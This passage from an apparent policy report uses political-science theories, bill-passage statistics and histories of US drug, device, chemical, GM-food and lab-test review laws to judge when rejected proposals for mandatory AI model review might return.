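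A sponsor who follows this pattern will trade away details and keep the main duty. Of the four questions that identify a proposal, the answers to who, when and to whom should change first. The answer to whether a developer must submit a model at all should change last, and probably only after somebody new takes power. If so, the three years since Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework are too short to tell whether an idea has failed.

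### Birkland: what a sudden harm can do

Kingdon mentioned disasters as one of several things that draw attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time.

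The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska shows how such an event can get a stalled bill passed. Congress had argued about a general law on liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s. One of the main obstacles was disagreement over whether the federal law should displace stricter state laws, which is also an obstacle to AI legislation today. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the spill, and the act left the state laws in force.

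The drug-safety laws that followed poisonings are well-known successes, but they are not typical, and many disasters lead to much less. Birkland found that few organised groups pressed for measures to reduce hurricane damage, so after a storm Congress talked mainly about relief. Many organised groups were active after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, but the visible damage was slight, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power drew opposite lessons from the accident.

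An accident helps a rejected proposal if a group already wants the proposal and it plausibly would have prevented the harm. Attention fades, so a proposal that hasn't advanced within a year or two of the accident has probably lost the advantage.

### Where the four accounts disagree

Researchers disagree most about whether waiting helps a rejected proposal. Kingdon thought that time spent arguing for an idea improves its chances. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected time to matter, but mostly by changing the details. Baumgartner and Jones thought a bill could sit in a hostile committee for ten years without getting any closer to passage. Birkland's work gives little reason to expect waiting to help unless something terrible happens.

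The two theories also differ on how much of a proposal will survive. Baumgartner and Jones expected change to be large when it comes. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith described coalitions that bargain over details, which suggests that a returning proposal will look like a compromise unless its opponents have lost power.

| Account | What should come before a return | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
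| Kingdon | Years of drafting and argument, then a sponsor who ties an existing text to a newly urgent problem | Congress adopts a duty that nobody had promoted beforehand |
| Baumgartner and Jones | A new public picture of the subject and a new institution deciding it | The same committee, under the same chair, strengthens the law a little every year |
| Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith | A change in who governs, or a decade of argument among experts | Opponents who are still in power accept the main duty within a year or two, with no outside shock |
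| Birkland | A sudden harm that an organised group can use | The duty returns and passes in a period without any such harm |

A single law can rarely show which explanation is right, because an accident, an election and a new committee chair may all fall within a few months. Individual legislators' votes can help separate these causes. Suppose a chamber that rejected mandatory review passes it two years later. If the extra votes come from members who voted no the first time, an accident or a new argument has probably persuaded them, as Birkland or Kingdon would expect. If they come mostly from new members, the election changed the outcome, and the advocacy coalition framework fits better. Dated statements also help, since an attack in July can't explain why a senator endorsed mandatory testing in June.

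### How long a proposal stays alive

Studies that count outcomes are harder to find than theories, partly because researchers have tended to study laws that passed. Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005), in *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, set out to correct this by drawing a stratified random sample of 60 proposals from the Congress of 1989–90, including proposals that never came near a vote. They counted identical or nearly identical bills as one proposal, whether the bills were introduced in one Congress or several. They measured support by counting sponsors and cosponsors, which works even for bills that never get a vote.

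They found that proposals generally stay on the agenda for only a short time. Most ideas that Congress doesn't adopt disappear without opponents having to defeat them again. The researchers' measure, the number of cosponsors, is also practical for AI bills. If it rises from one Congress to the next, the proposal is gaining support in a way that speeches and press releases don't show.

A study of lobbying seems to contradict this. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues on which interest groups were lobbying in Washington. On 87 of them, the lobbying continued past the first two years of observation. On 62 of those, it had also begun at least two years earlier, so those 62 disputes lasted six years or more.

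Most of the gap comes from what each team counted. Burstein and colleagues followed particular texts, while Baumgartner and colleagues followed disputes, which can continue as texts are dropped and replaced. The lobbying study also leaned towards subjects that many organisations cared about, which last longer. In AI policy, the argument over review before release will probably go on for years, while most of the present bills will probably disappear, including some with the best-known sponsors.

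Reintroduction on its own is weak evidence of progress. In *The Legislative Recycling Bin*, González-Aller (2018) studied House bills from 1979 to 2015 and identified those that the same sponsor had introduced before. A substantial share of the bills in any Congress had appeared earlier or would appear again. The repeated bills were less likely to succeed at several stages of the process.

That doesn't mean reintroducing a bill harms it. Reintroduced bills are ones that failed before, and something presumably held them back the first time. Sponsors may also have purposes other than passing a law. González-Aller examined the Health Equity and Accountability Act, which members of the Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific American caucuses had put forward since 2003, and concluded that lawmaking was only one of their reasons for reintroducing it. A legislator may want to keep a coalition together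 or show voters where the party stands.

### How often policy changes after a first failure

Baumgartner and colleagues' study provides the most useful figure for judging a rejected proposal, and how they chose the issues affects what it means. They picked lobbying organisations at random from federal disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue he or she had dealt with. The sample therefore included obscure disputes, such as what Medicare pays for a cervical cancer test, as well as prominent ones, such as trade with China. They interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years, or two Congresses.

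After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, and it had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 17. After four years the figures were 58, 13 and 27. So policy had changed significantly on ten of the 68 issues where it had not changed in the first two years. The researchers classed a change as significant when it had a large effect and the advocates got most or all of what they wanted.

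This fits Baumgartner and Jones's picture of long stability and large jumps, perhaps unsurprisingly, since Baumgartner worked on both. The study's explanation is friction. Committee chairs and party leaders have little time, so a proposal needs a lot of support to get any of it, and once a subject has that much support, legislators see little point in a small adjustment. Small steps were the exception. In one case, advocates who wanted health insurance to cover hearing tests for newborns got 22 grants to states of about $150,000 each.

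When George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton in 2001, the change of president revived some dead proposals and ended others that were still active. It affected 17 of the 87 issues open at the time. Policy moved faster on seven, and Bush reversed Clinton's policy on three. The other seven dropped off Congress's agenda or got onto it for the first time. Clinton vetoed a repeal of the federal estate tax in 2000, and Bush signed a phased repeal the next year. Clinton also vetoed a bill to store nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which became law after Bush took it up.

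The doctors' bargaining bill had lost support by the time it returned. It would have let doctors negotiate fees with insurers as a group, and it passed the House by a wide margin under Clinton before stalling in the Senate. A similar bill followed within a year, but by 2001 the original sponsor had left Congress, the new administration had little sympathy for the proposal, and few others with power were still interested. The new bill attracted 42 cosponsors and never got a hearing.

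The new presidency affected nine of the 21 strongly partisan issues but only one of the 38 nonpartisan ones. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effects of the election from those of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which came eight months into Bush's term.

The president's position was one of the strongest predictors of policy change in the study. The administration actively defended the existing policy on 18 issues, and only one of them changed significantly within two years. It pushed for change on 12 issues, and seven changed significantly. In a statistical model that held other factors constant, challengers had a 6% chance of getting at least a modest change within two years when the administration defended the existing policy, and a 24% chance otherwise. Administrations probably choose some fights because they expect to win, so part of the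 gap may reflect their choice of issue. The samples are also small. Even so, an estimate of a mandatory review bill's chances should account for the president's position.

Money and public attention mattered less than people tend to assume. The two sides usually had similar resources, because a rich lobby on one side drew a rich lobby onto the other. When the side seeking change had far more resources, it got some change in five of 12 cases. Heavy coverage in the press and in Congress was only weakly related to policy change. Burstein, in *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, gives attention more weight, finding that the public can get what it wants, but mainly on the few issues it notices. Baumgartner and colleagues had only seven issues in their most prominent group, too few to settle the question. Policy changed significantly on four of the seven, and three of those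 four were major presidential initiatives.

They also found rival camps of reformers on 22 issues, each promoting a different change and working against the others. In late 2026, several bills that named different testers and granted different powers were competing for support from people who all wanted some form of AI review. Defenders of existing policy are seldom divided this way, because they only have to agree that nothing should change.

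### What happens after a veto

Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* reviews the research on vetoes, including his own book *Veto Bargaining* (2000), which covered all 434 vetoes from 1945 to 1992. Presidents vetoed about 2% of the bills Congress passed, but as much as 20% of very important bills under divided government, when the president's party did not control Congress. Congress tried to override about half of the vetoes it could override, and succeeded in about 45% of those attempts.

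Minor bills generally did not return after a veto, because floor time in Congress is scarce and few leaders will use it twice on something small. Important bills often came back, commonly with changes that brought them closer to the president's position.

Cameron explains this as bargaining under uncertainty. Congress doesn't know exactly what the president will accept, so it sends a bill close to what it wants. Congress learns from a veto that it guessed wrong, and makes concessions in the next version. The president has a reason to veto even a bill he could accept, because a better one may follow. But he risks Congress giving up and sending nothing. California's SB 1047 and its lighter successor, SB 53, follow the same pattern at the state level.

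Cameron measured the concessions using members' votes. Researchers can place members on a left-right scale from their voting records, then find the point that best separates those who voted for a bill from those who voted against it. The existing law was the same at both votes on a vetoed bill and its successor, so if the dividing point moved towards the president between the votes, the content of the bill had presumably moved that way too. This method is less direct than comparing the duties in the two texts.

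Cameron describes "blame game" vetoes, in which the party opposing the president passes a popular bill so that voters will see the president reject it. Such a bill typically passes on party lines shortly before a presidential election, and Congress has no chance of overriding the veto. Its sponsors have no reason to soften it, so it may come back almost unchanged once a new president takes office. The usual example is the law that guarantees workers unpaid family and medical leave, which George H. W. Bush vetoed and Bill Clinton signed within weeks of taking office in 1993.

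The bargaining Cameron described may be less common now. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* points to a sharp fall in the number of vetoes over three decades, which leaves fewer chances for a second round. Presidents now rely more on threats. Of 844 threatened bills, only 186 reached the president's desk. Presidents signed 133 of those, and Congress enacted another eight over a veto. More than three-quarters of the threatened bills therefore failed to get through Congress, compared with 58% of bills that had passed one chamber and drew no threat. The comparison is rough because presidents threaten the bills they most dislike. When a proposal never reaches the president, its sponsors have no veto message and have to guess which changes would satisfy him.

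### Proposals that come back inside other bills

Counting bills misses one of the main ways a proposal returns, as part of another bill. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015), in *Cracking the black box of lawmaking*, use the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, as their example. Its bill number, H.R. 3590, first belonged to a seven-page bill about mortgage help for military personnel. When Congress enacted the bill, it had more than 900 pages on health care.

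In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) used software to compare each section of a law with the sections of other bills and find shared passages. They report that very few bills become law, but that the ones that do often contain language from bills that failed. An official record would list the failed bills as dead in committee, even though some of their language had become law.

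LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* suggests that "hitchhikers", proposals carried inside other bills, attract less notice than separate bills, so other legislators are probably more likely to judge them on their merits than on their value to one party. This makes hitchhiking attractive for a modest duty, such as incident reporting, but less promising for a power to block the release of AI models, which companies would notice in any bill.

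Researchers have used the same approach on state legislatures. *Text as Policy* describes an algorithm that looks for similar sequences of words in state bills. The researchers checked it against three sets of known cases. It would be a quick way to see whether a state AI bill borrows from one that failed elsewhere.

Shared wording suggests that a proposal has returned but doesn't prove it. Software would find a near-perfect match between the hypothetical testing law and the voluntary invitation copied from it, even though the invitation imposes no duty. If a legislator rewrote the same duty in new words, the software would give the new text a low score and miss a real return.

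### Turning a chance per Congress into a chance over several

People often ask whether a proposal will pass eventually, while most figures cover a single two-year Congress. If the chance in each Congress is *p*, the chance of failure is 1 − *p*. The chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, provided that *p* stays the same and that one failure doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

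1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Baumgartner and colleagues found that of the 68 issues on which policy had not changed after two years, ten changed in the next two, so *p* is about 0.147 (10 ÷ 68). The chance of failing in three Congresses in a row is 0.853³, or about 0.62, so the chance of a change within six years is about 38%.

First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, counted 108,086 bills introduced from 1999 to 2016, of which 3,728 (3%) became law. Among House bills with at least 218 sponsors, a majority of the chamber, 102 out of 450 (23%) became law.

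| Basis for *p* | One Congress | Two | Three | Five (ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bill, 1999–2016 (3,728 of 108,086) | 3% | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Lobbied issue where the administration defended existing policy (1 of 18, significant change) | 6% | 11% | 16% | 25% |
| Lobbied issue that had not changed after two years (10 of 68) | 15% | 27% | 38% | 55% |
| House bill with 218 or more sponsors (102 of 450) | 23% | 40% | 54% | 72% |

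The columns on the right are less reliable than they look, because *p* rarely stays the same. In Baumgartner and colleagues' data, policy changed on 30 of the 98 issues (31%) in the first two years. At a constant 31% every two years, it would have changed on 52% of them after four years. The actual figure was 41%, because policy changed first on the easier issues and the chance for the rest fell by half, to 15%.

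If the chance kept halving with each further Congress, from 15% to 7% and so on, the total over ten years would be about 26%, compared with the 55% in the table, which assumes a constant rate. The study stopped after four years, so nobody knows whether the halving continues, but a constant rate probably overstates the chance for a proposal that has already failed several times for the same reason.

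The four theories can be read as claims about how *p* changes. Softening up would raise it slowly. A new venue or a disaster would raise it suddenly, but the increase from a disaster would later fade. When *p* differs from one Congress to the next, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, with one factor for each Congress.

A hypothetical proposal might have a 5% chance of success in each of four quiet Congresses and a 50% chance in a fifth, when a policy window opens. Its chance over the ten years is about 59%. A constant rate of 14%, the average of the five figures, gives a similar total of 53%, but it is nearly three times the actual chance in each quiet Congress and far below it in the fifth. A base rate is therefore more useful for estimating whether a proposal will ever succeed than for estimating when.

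### Why these rates mislead

The rates in the table measure how often a bill becomes law or policy changes, not how often a rejected proposal returns. A well-known bill is far more likely to be reintroduced than to pass, because reintroduction takes only one willing legislator. An estimate should keep the two probabilities separate. A mandatory testing bill could be almost certain to return in the next Congress and still have only a one-in-ten chance of passing there.

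Baumgartner and colleagues' 15% also covers change in any direction. Their unit of analysis was the issue, so a law that moved policy further from the original proposal would count as a change. One example would be a federal law that displaced state AI review rules and put nothing in their place. The chance of success for supporters of one particular proposal must therefore be lower than 15%, perhaps much lower.

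These findings also depend on which bills were studied. A typical bill among the 108,086 is little known, and its sponsor may not seriously expect it to pass, so 3% is too low for a proposal that party leaders are discussing. Bills with 218 sponsors already have the support of a majority of the House, so their rate is too high for a bill with a dozen. Cameron's finding that vetoed bills come back applies mainly to the most important legislation. Anyone applying these findings to an AI bill has to decide which group it belongs to, and that can change within months if an accident draws heavy news coverage to the subject.

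Studies also differ in what they count as the "same" proposal. Burstein and colleagues required nearly identical bills, González-Aller the same sponsor, and Wilkerson and colleagues shared passages, while Baumgartner and colleagues required only the same dispute. For example, the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in 2023 was never a bill, so it could not count as returning under Burstein and colleagues' definition. Under Baumgartner and colleagues' definition, the issue continued. Under the definition used in this report, the senators' 2025 evaluation bill was a return of the framework.

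Anyone who says how often rejected AI proposals return should therefore say how they define a return. Under a loose definition, nearly every proposal rejected since 2023 has come back, including those that returned as voluntary schemes. If a return has to keep the duty to submit a model for review, neither SB 53 nor Trump's June 2026 order qualifies.

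## Compare earlier review laws in other fields

Nobody yet knows how most of the AI proposals will end, but laws on drugs, medical devices, chemicals and food have histories going back decades. People who want review of AI models often cite drug law as the example to follow. In six American cases, rejected proposals came back quickly, slowly, in pieces or not at all. The 1938 drug law needs the closest look. It is the best-known example of a stalled bill that passed because of a disaster, and the usual account gets an important part of it wrong.

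### The drug bill of 1933

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the FDA could act only after a product had gone on sale. It could seize a drug with a false label but could not stop the sale of a lethal drug whose label was accurate.

The law professor David Cavers helped draft a replacement bill and later wrote its history, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He counts five years and a day from the bill's introduction to the last vote in Congress. He admits he is "a biased judge", but he records the bill's losses as carefully as its gains.

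Senator Royal Copeland, a New York Democrat and physician, introduced the bill in June 1933 and later admitted he had not read all of it first. It extended the law to cosmetics and medical devices, banned misleading advertisements, required companies to print the formulas of their own-brand medicines on the label, and outlawed drugs that were dangerous when used as directed.

The affected companies had factories, shops or farms in nearly every congressional district. Newspapers and magazines feared for their advertising income and mostly ignored the bill or attacked it. The *New York Times* put the bill on the front page once, because of a disturbance in the Senate gallery. President Roosevelt supported it but never made it a priority.

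Copeland repeatedly rewrote the bill to reduce opposition. The Senate passed a version in May 1935 and the House passed another in June 1936, but the two chambers disagreed over who should police advertising. The House wanted to leave it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already did the job and lobbied hard to keep it. Copeland offered a compromise, the House rejected it 190 to 70, and the bill lapsed. The Senate passed the bill again in 1937, but the House did not act on it.

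Cavers noticed that the industry never used its full strength against the bill. He thought companies feared that defeating it would make customers suspicious, and that another campaign would follow anyway. Most therefore wanted a weak law that would settle the matter. Opponents who expect a proposal to return have a reason to bargain over it while it is still pending.

### The deaths of 1937

In the summer of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee looked for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as an antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but ran no safety tests, because the law did not require any. It then sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

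Many of the patients were children with sore throats. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, put the number of deaths at 73 or more. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) gives 105.

The FDA sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest of the medicine, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA had the legal authority to seize it because the label was false. "Elixir" implied an alcoholic solution, and this one contained no alcohol. Ballentine writes that the FDA could not have seized the product if Massengill had called it a "solution".

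Before the end of the year, Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller one in the House, and a House committee added it to Copeland's main bill. Copeland died a few days after the final vote, of a condition that overwork had aggravated. Roosevelt signed the combined text in June 1938.

### What the stalled bills left out

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug act by political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, describes the idea that regulation follows crises as commonplace among scholars. If the stalled drug bills had required review before sale, the act would be a clear case of a rejected review proposal returning after a disaster.

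According to Cavers, the original 1933 bill did not include licensing. Its drafters had instructions to keep the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after the event. They knew that licensing would protect people better, but Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted it, and he doubted that officials could have run such a system with the science of the time. The nearest thing to licensing in the bill was a power to require permits from food plants when contamination with micro-organisms threatened public health, and this provision survived into the act.

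Some later histories say that the original bill required companies to prove a drug safe before selling it, and that the industry had the requirement removed. They may have misread a clause that made a drug illegal if it "is or may be" dangerous when used as directed. Copeland dropped "or may be" in 1934, but the clause applied to drugs already on sale, and the government had to prove the danger. Cavers compares the successive bills section by section and finds that none written before the deaths required companies to submit a drug for review. He thought the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had passed the 1933 bill at once. The FDA would only have had a better reason to seize the bottles.

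The 1938 bill was therefore a returning proposal, but its requirement for review before sale was new. The FDA's history, *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*, makes the same distinction by crediting the public outcry with both reshaping the drug provisions and pushing the bill through Congress.

The case is therefore weak evidence that a defeated review duty will come back after an accident, but better evidence that an accident can lead legislators to add a much stronger duty to a milder bill that happens to be pending. In late 2026 Congress had several milder AI bills pending, and any of them could be amended in the same way.

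The case also doesn't fit well with the idea that Congress adopts only what specialists have long promoted. Officials considered licensing in 1933 but dropped it as hopeless, and four years later a bill was ready within weeks. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book on the FDA, says the agency's officials worked to exploit openings to expand their influence. Such openings help people who can draft a bill quickly and already have a sponsor.

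The new duty lost some of its force between the first draft and the act. Copeland's separate bill would have banned any new drug whose safety experts did not generally recognise, unless the maker held an official finding that the drug was "not unsafe". Under the act as passed, the company filed an application with:

- reports of its safety studies
- the drug's ingredients and composition
- its manufacturing methods
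- samples and the proposed label

Under the act, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the government refused it or postponed the decision, which it could do until 180 days after filing. Copeland's draft would have treated a lack of response as a refusal. Drugs already on the market needed no application for their existing uses.

### Kefauver's bill and thalidomide

By 1962 companies had filed about 13,000 applications, according to *Part III* of FDA's agency history. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, had opened hearings on drug prices. His 1961 bill was mainly about money and would have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years. It would also have required proof that a drug worked, whereas the 1938 act required only that it be safe.

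The Senate Judiciary Committee removed the patent provision. In June 1962, administration officials, committee staff and industry lawyers met without telling Kefauver and agreed on a much weaker text. He denounced it on the Senate floor, and the bill no longer seemed likely to bring serious reform.

Five weeks later the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market. Doctors abroad had prescribed the sedative to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with severe deformities. An American company, Richardson-Merrell, had applied to sell it in 1960. Kelsey found the evidence inadequate and asked for more before each 60-day limit ran out, which restarted the limit. Meanwhile, the company had given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors under the 1938 act's exemption for experimental use, and a small number of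 American children were harmed.

Congress passed a strengthened bill without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it in October 1962. Companies now had to show through properly controlled studies that a drug worked, and they had to notify the FDA before testing it on people. Most importantly for review, the FDA had to approve an application before the drug could be sold, which ended the 60-day default. The law also applied to drugs that had entered the market since 1938, and the FDA eventually judged more than a thousand of them ineffective.

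Kefauver's effectiveness requirement came back in a strong form about four months after the June meeting. His patent provision did not return, because thalidomide was a safety issue and added no support for the part of the bill that dealt with prices. Thalidomide was also an odd argument for a stricter law, since the existing review had worked. Supporters argued that the country had depended on one stubborn official, and that a less careful reviewer would have let the 60 days pass.

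### Medical devices

The 1938 act covered medical devices, but its section on new drugs did not apply to them, as Cavers notes. A company could sell a new heart valve without prior review. The Kennedy administration wanted the 1962 law to include review of devices, but Congress left that part out. Presidents Johnson and Nixon asked for a device law later in the decade.

In the meantime, the FDA stretched its existing powers by arguing that some products most people would call devices were legally drugs, and the courts agreed. In 1969 the Supreme Court accepted this argument for a paper disc that laboratories used to choose antibiotics. The agency could then review a few devices, but it had to win the argument for each one.

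Nixon's administration set up a committee under Theodore Cooper, who ran the government's heart research institute. In 1970 the committee reported that a search of ten years of medical literature had found about 10,000 injuries linked to medical devices, 731 of them fatal. It proposed sorting devices by risk and reserving full review for the most dangerous.

The Dalkon Shield then brought the subject to public attention. A. H. Robins, a Virginia drug company, began selling this contraceptive device in 1971, and more than two million American women used it. Some became pregnant with the device in place and developed severe infections, and several died. Robins stopped American sales in June 1974 at the FDA's request. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in May 1976.

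The Dalkon Shield probably sped up a law that officials and experts were already preparing, though some accounts name it as the cause. The Senate passed a device bill early in 1974, some months before Robins stopped selling the Shield. Harm from contraceptive devices may have helped that bill, since House members had heard testimony about deaths in 1973. But the Cooper committee's plan, which the 1976 act largely followed, was older than the testimony and the bill.

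The act put devices into three classes. The riskiest generally needed FDA approval, based on evidence of safety and effectiveness. Devices already on the market could stay on sale without it until the FDA asked for applications, which for some types took decades. A new device could also avoid full review if its maker showed that it was "substantially equivalent" to one sold before the act. Congress meant this as a bridge between old and new products, but it became the normal route. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that a full review took about 1,200 hours of the FDA's time and an equivalence check about 20.

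California passed a law in 1970 that required approval of medical devices before sale, and about a dozen other states had device laws by the time the federal proposal came back and passed in 1976. The states' laws had shown that review was possible, but the federal act barred states from keeping requirements that differed from its own.

### Chemicals

In 1971 the Nixon administration proposed a Toxic Substances Control Act that would have let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set testing standards for new chemicals and restrict dangerous ones. The House and Senate each passed versions in 1972 and again in 1973, but both times they failed to agree on a common text, mostly because they disagreed about how closely the EPA should examine a chemical before anyone made it. The EPA estimated the law would cost around $100 million a year, while Dow Chemical estimated $2 billion.

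Several harms became public while the bills were stuck. Workers at a Kentucky plastics factory developed a rare liver cancer from vinyl chloride in 1974. In 1975 workers at a Virginia plant fell ill from Kepone, an insecticide. Officials also found PCBs, a group of industrial oils, in fish in the Hudson River and many other places. President Ford signed the act in October 1976.

The duty to review new chemicals did not match the accidents well, because it would have missed PCBs, which had been in use since around 1930. Congress named PCBs in the act and phased them out. It accepted the review of new chemicals at the same time, partly because the old ones had frightened people.

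That review was light. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical and could go ahead if the EPA did not act. It had to submit any safety data it had but did not have to produce new data, and most notices included no health tests. The EPA could block a chemical, but it first had to find grounds, often with very little information. About 62,000 existing chemicals were listed as needing no notice. In the terms used for AI proposals, this review falls between notification and testing.

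### Genetically modified foods

Since the 1990s the FDA has invited developers of genetically modified crops to consult it before selling their products. The developer sends a summary of its safety data, and the FDA replies by letter, stating whether it has further questions. In January 2001, two days before President Clinton left office, the agency proposed to make this process compulsory and require developers to notify it at least 120 days before marketing a food. The rule would not have required FDA approval, but the public would have known which products the agency had examined.

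The Bush administration never finished the rule, and no later administration has revived it. Accepting the FDA's invitation is still voluntary, and in 2024 the agency extended it to plants made with newer gene-editing methods.

This proposal probably failed because the voluntary scheme was already giving officials what they wanted. The FDA believed that every developer had consulted it, so a rule would have added little to what it received. Opposition from companies does not explain the failure, since the biotechnology industry's main trade group broadly favoured a compulsory notice that would reassure customers. The proposal had few opponents, but few supporters thought it worth a fight, and consumer groups that wanted real approval had no great enthusiasm for a mere notice.

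Harm was also hard to find. In 2000 StarLink, a modified corn that regulators had allowed only for animal feed, turned up in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested the blood of 28 people who had reported allergic reactions and found no sign that the corn was to blame. The recall was sudden and well known, but campaigners had no confirmed victims to cite.

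In 2016 Congress required companies to disclose genetically modified ingredients in food, overriding a stricter labelling law in Vermont. This did not revive the 2001 proposal, which called for notice to a regulator rather than disclosure on a package.

This is probably the closest historical match to AI in the United States today, where the leading developers already give a government office access to their models by agreement. If they all keep doing so, officials may see little reason to require it. The comparison weakens if a major developer refuses, or if the voluntary tests prove too short or too shallow to find the problems officials worry about.

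### Laboratory tests

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs and runs, without buying a kit from a manufacturer. Many genetic and cancer tests are developed this way. After 1976 the FDA maintained that these tests were medical devices, but it generally chose not to enforce the device rules on them.

In October 2014 the FDA published draft guidance that would have ended this policy over nine years, starting with the tests that posed the greatest risk. Laboratories and pathologists objected that they were practising medicine, and that an agency could not impose such duties through guidance. In November 2016, ten days after Donald Trump was elected president, the FDA announced that it would not finish the guidance and would leave the question to the new administration and Congress.

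The pandemic then gave both sides arguments. In February 2020, university laboratories had coronavirus tests ready but could not use them without the FDA's emergency permission, and the delay became a scandal. That August, Trump's health department barred the FDA from requiring review of these tests unless it first made a formal rule. But FDA officials reported that 82 of the first 125 applications they received from laboratories for coronavirus tests had design or validation problems. Biden's health department lifted the restriction on the FDA in 2021.

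Supporters in Congress tried a compromise, the VALID Act, which would have created a separate system of review for all diagnostic tests. In 2022 a Senate committee attached it to a bill that Congress had to pass to renew the FDA's fees. Party leaders left it out of the final version in September and out of the year-end spending bill in December.

The FDA went back to its existing powers and issued a final rule in May 2024, to take effect in stages over four years. In a large concession to the laboratories, the agency said it would generally not demand review of tests already in use. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that the 1976 act covers physical products and that a laboratory's test is a service. The government did not appeal, so only Congress can restore the review requirement.

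This proposal came back without a disaster to prompt it, because FDA staff believed in it and a sympathetic administration let them proceed. But such a return is fragile. Each change of president between 2016 and 2025 altered the policy, and a court struck down the rule as soon as it considered whether Congress had authorised it. Kefauver's amendments and the device law, which were statutes, have lasted for half a century or more.

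### The cases side by side

The table gives two intervals because the length depends on the starting date. Both end with the law or final rule that followed, but one starts with the proposal and the other with the first clear defeat or abandonment.

| Case | Why it failed at first | From proposal | From first defeat | Trigger | What changed in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs: bill of 1933 | Industry and publishers opposed it; the chambers split over advertising | 5 years | 2 years | Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | Lost control of advertising; gained review of new drugs, which earlier versions lacked |
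| Drugs: Kefauver's bill of 1961 | Committee and administration weakened it | 18 months | 4 months | Thalidomide, 1962 | Lost the patent provision; required proof of effectiveness and FDA approval |
| Medical devices: 1962 | Congress left it out of the drug law | 14 years | 14 years | Injury report of 1970; Dalkon Shield | Full review only for the riskiest devices; older devices could stay on sale |
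| Chemicals: 1971 | Chambers disagreed over review of new chemicals | Over 5 years | 4 years | Vinyl chloride, Kepone and PCBs | 90-day notice with no general duty to test; existing chemicals exempt |
| Genetically modified foods: 2001 | New administration left the rule unfinished | Not returned | Not returned | None | Voluntary consultation continued |
| Laboratory tests: 2014 | FDA shelved it after an election | Over 9 years | Over 7 years | Change of administration; failure of a bill in Congress | Shorter phase-in, existing tests mostly spared; annulled in 2025 |

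When a harm helped bring about a law, Congress already had a bill on the subject or had recently debated one. The drug bill of 1933 and the chemicals proposal both passed in the third Congress that considered them, while device legislation passed in the eighth, counting from 1962. These cases vary too much for an average to mean much. The time since rejection mattered less than whether a sponsor, a bill text and an organised group were ready when something went wrong, as Kingdon and Birkland would expect.

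The laws that passed for drugs, medical devices and chemicals also shared a weakness, because each at first let at least some new products go on sale if the regulator failed to object in time. Congress reversed this default for drugs in 1962, after 24 years. Under the 1976 device law, a maker that claimed equivalence with an older product could start selling after 90 days unless the FDA objected, and Congress ended that in 1990. In 2016, 40 years after the chemicals act, Congress required the EPA to reach a decision on each new substance.

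In each of these fields, a mild review law later grew stricter, and a revived proposal for AI review may well follow the same path. Gottheimer's bill, which would let a developer deploy its model if the NSA missed the deadline, resembles the drug law of 1938 more than the one of 1962. Supporters of licensing could reasonably regard such a law as a first stage, while opponents could cite the same history as a reason to resist even a mild version.

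The other regular concession was to exempt products that people already used. The drug, device and chemical laws and the laboratory rule all exempted most of them at first. This removes the opponents who have the most to lose right away. The exemption would weaken review of AI models less than it weakened review of chemicals, since companies replace their models within a year or two, while some of the exempt chemicals are still in production.

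### How far the comparison reaches

Four of the six cases led to lasting statutes, but six cases are too few to estimate a rate, and one of the four is the 1938 act, where review was an addition. The six are also famous. People remember proposals that became laws, and they remember the laboratory rule because it ended in court. Including a few lesser-known proposals would change the count.

In 1962 President Kennedy asked Congress to require companies to prove that cosmetics were safe before selling them. Sixty years later Congress passed a law that makes companies register their products and keep evidence of safety, but the FDA still doesn't approve cosmetics before sale.

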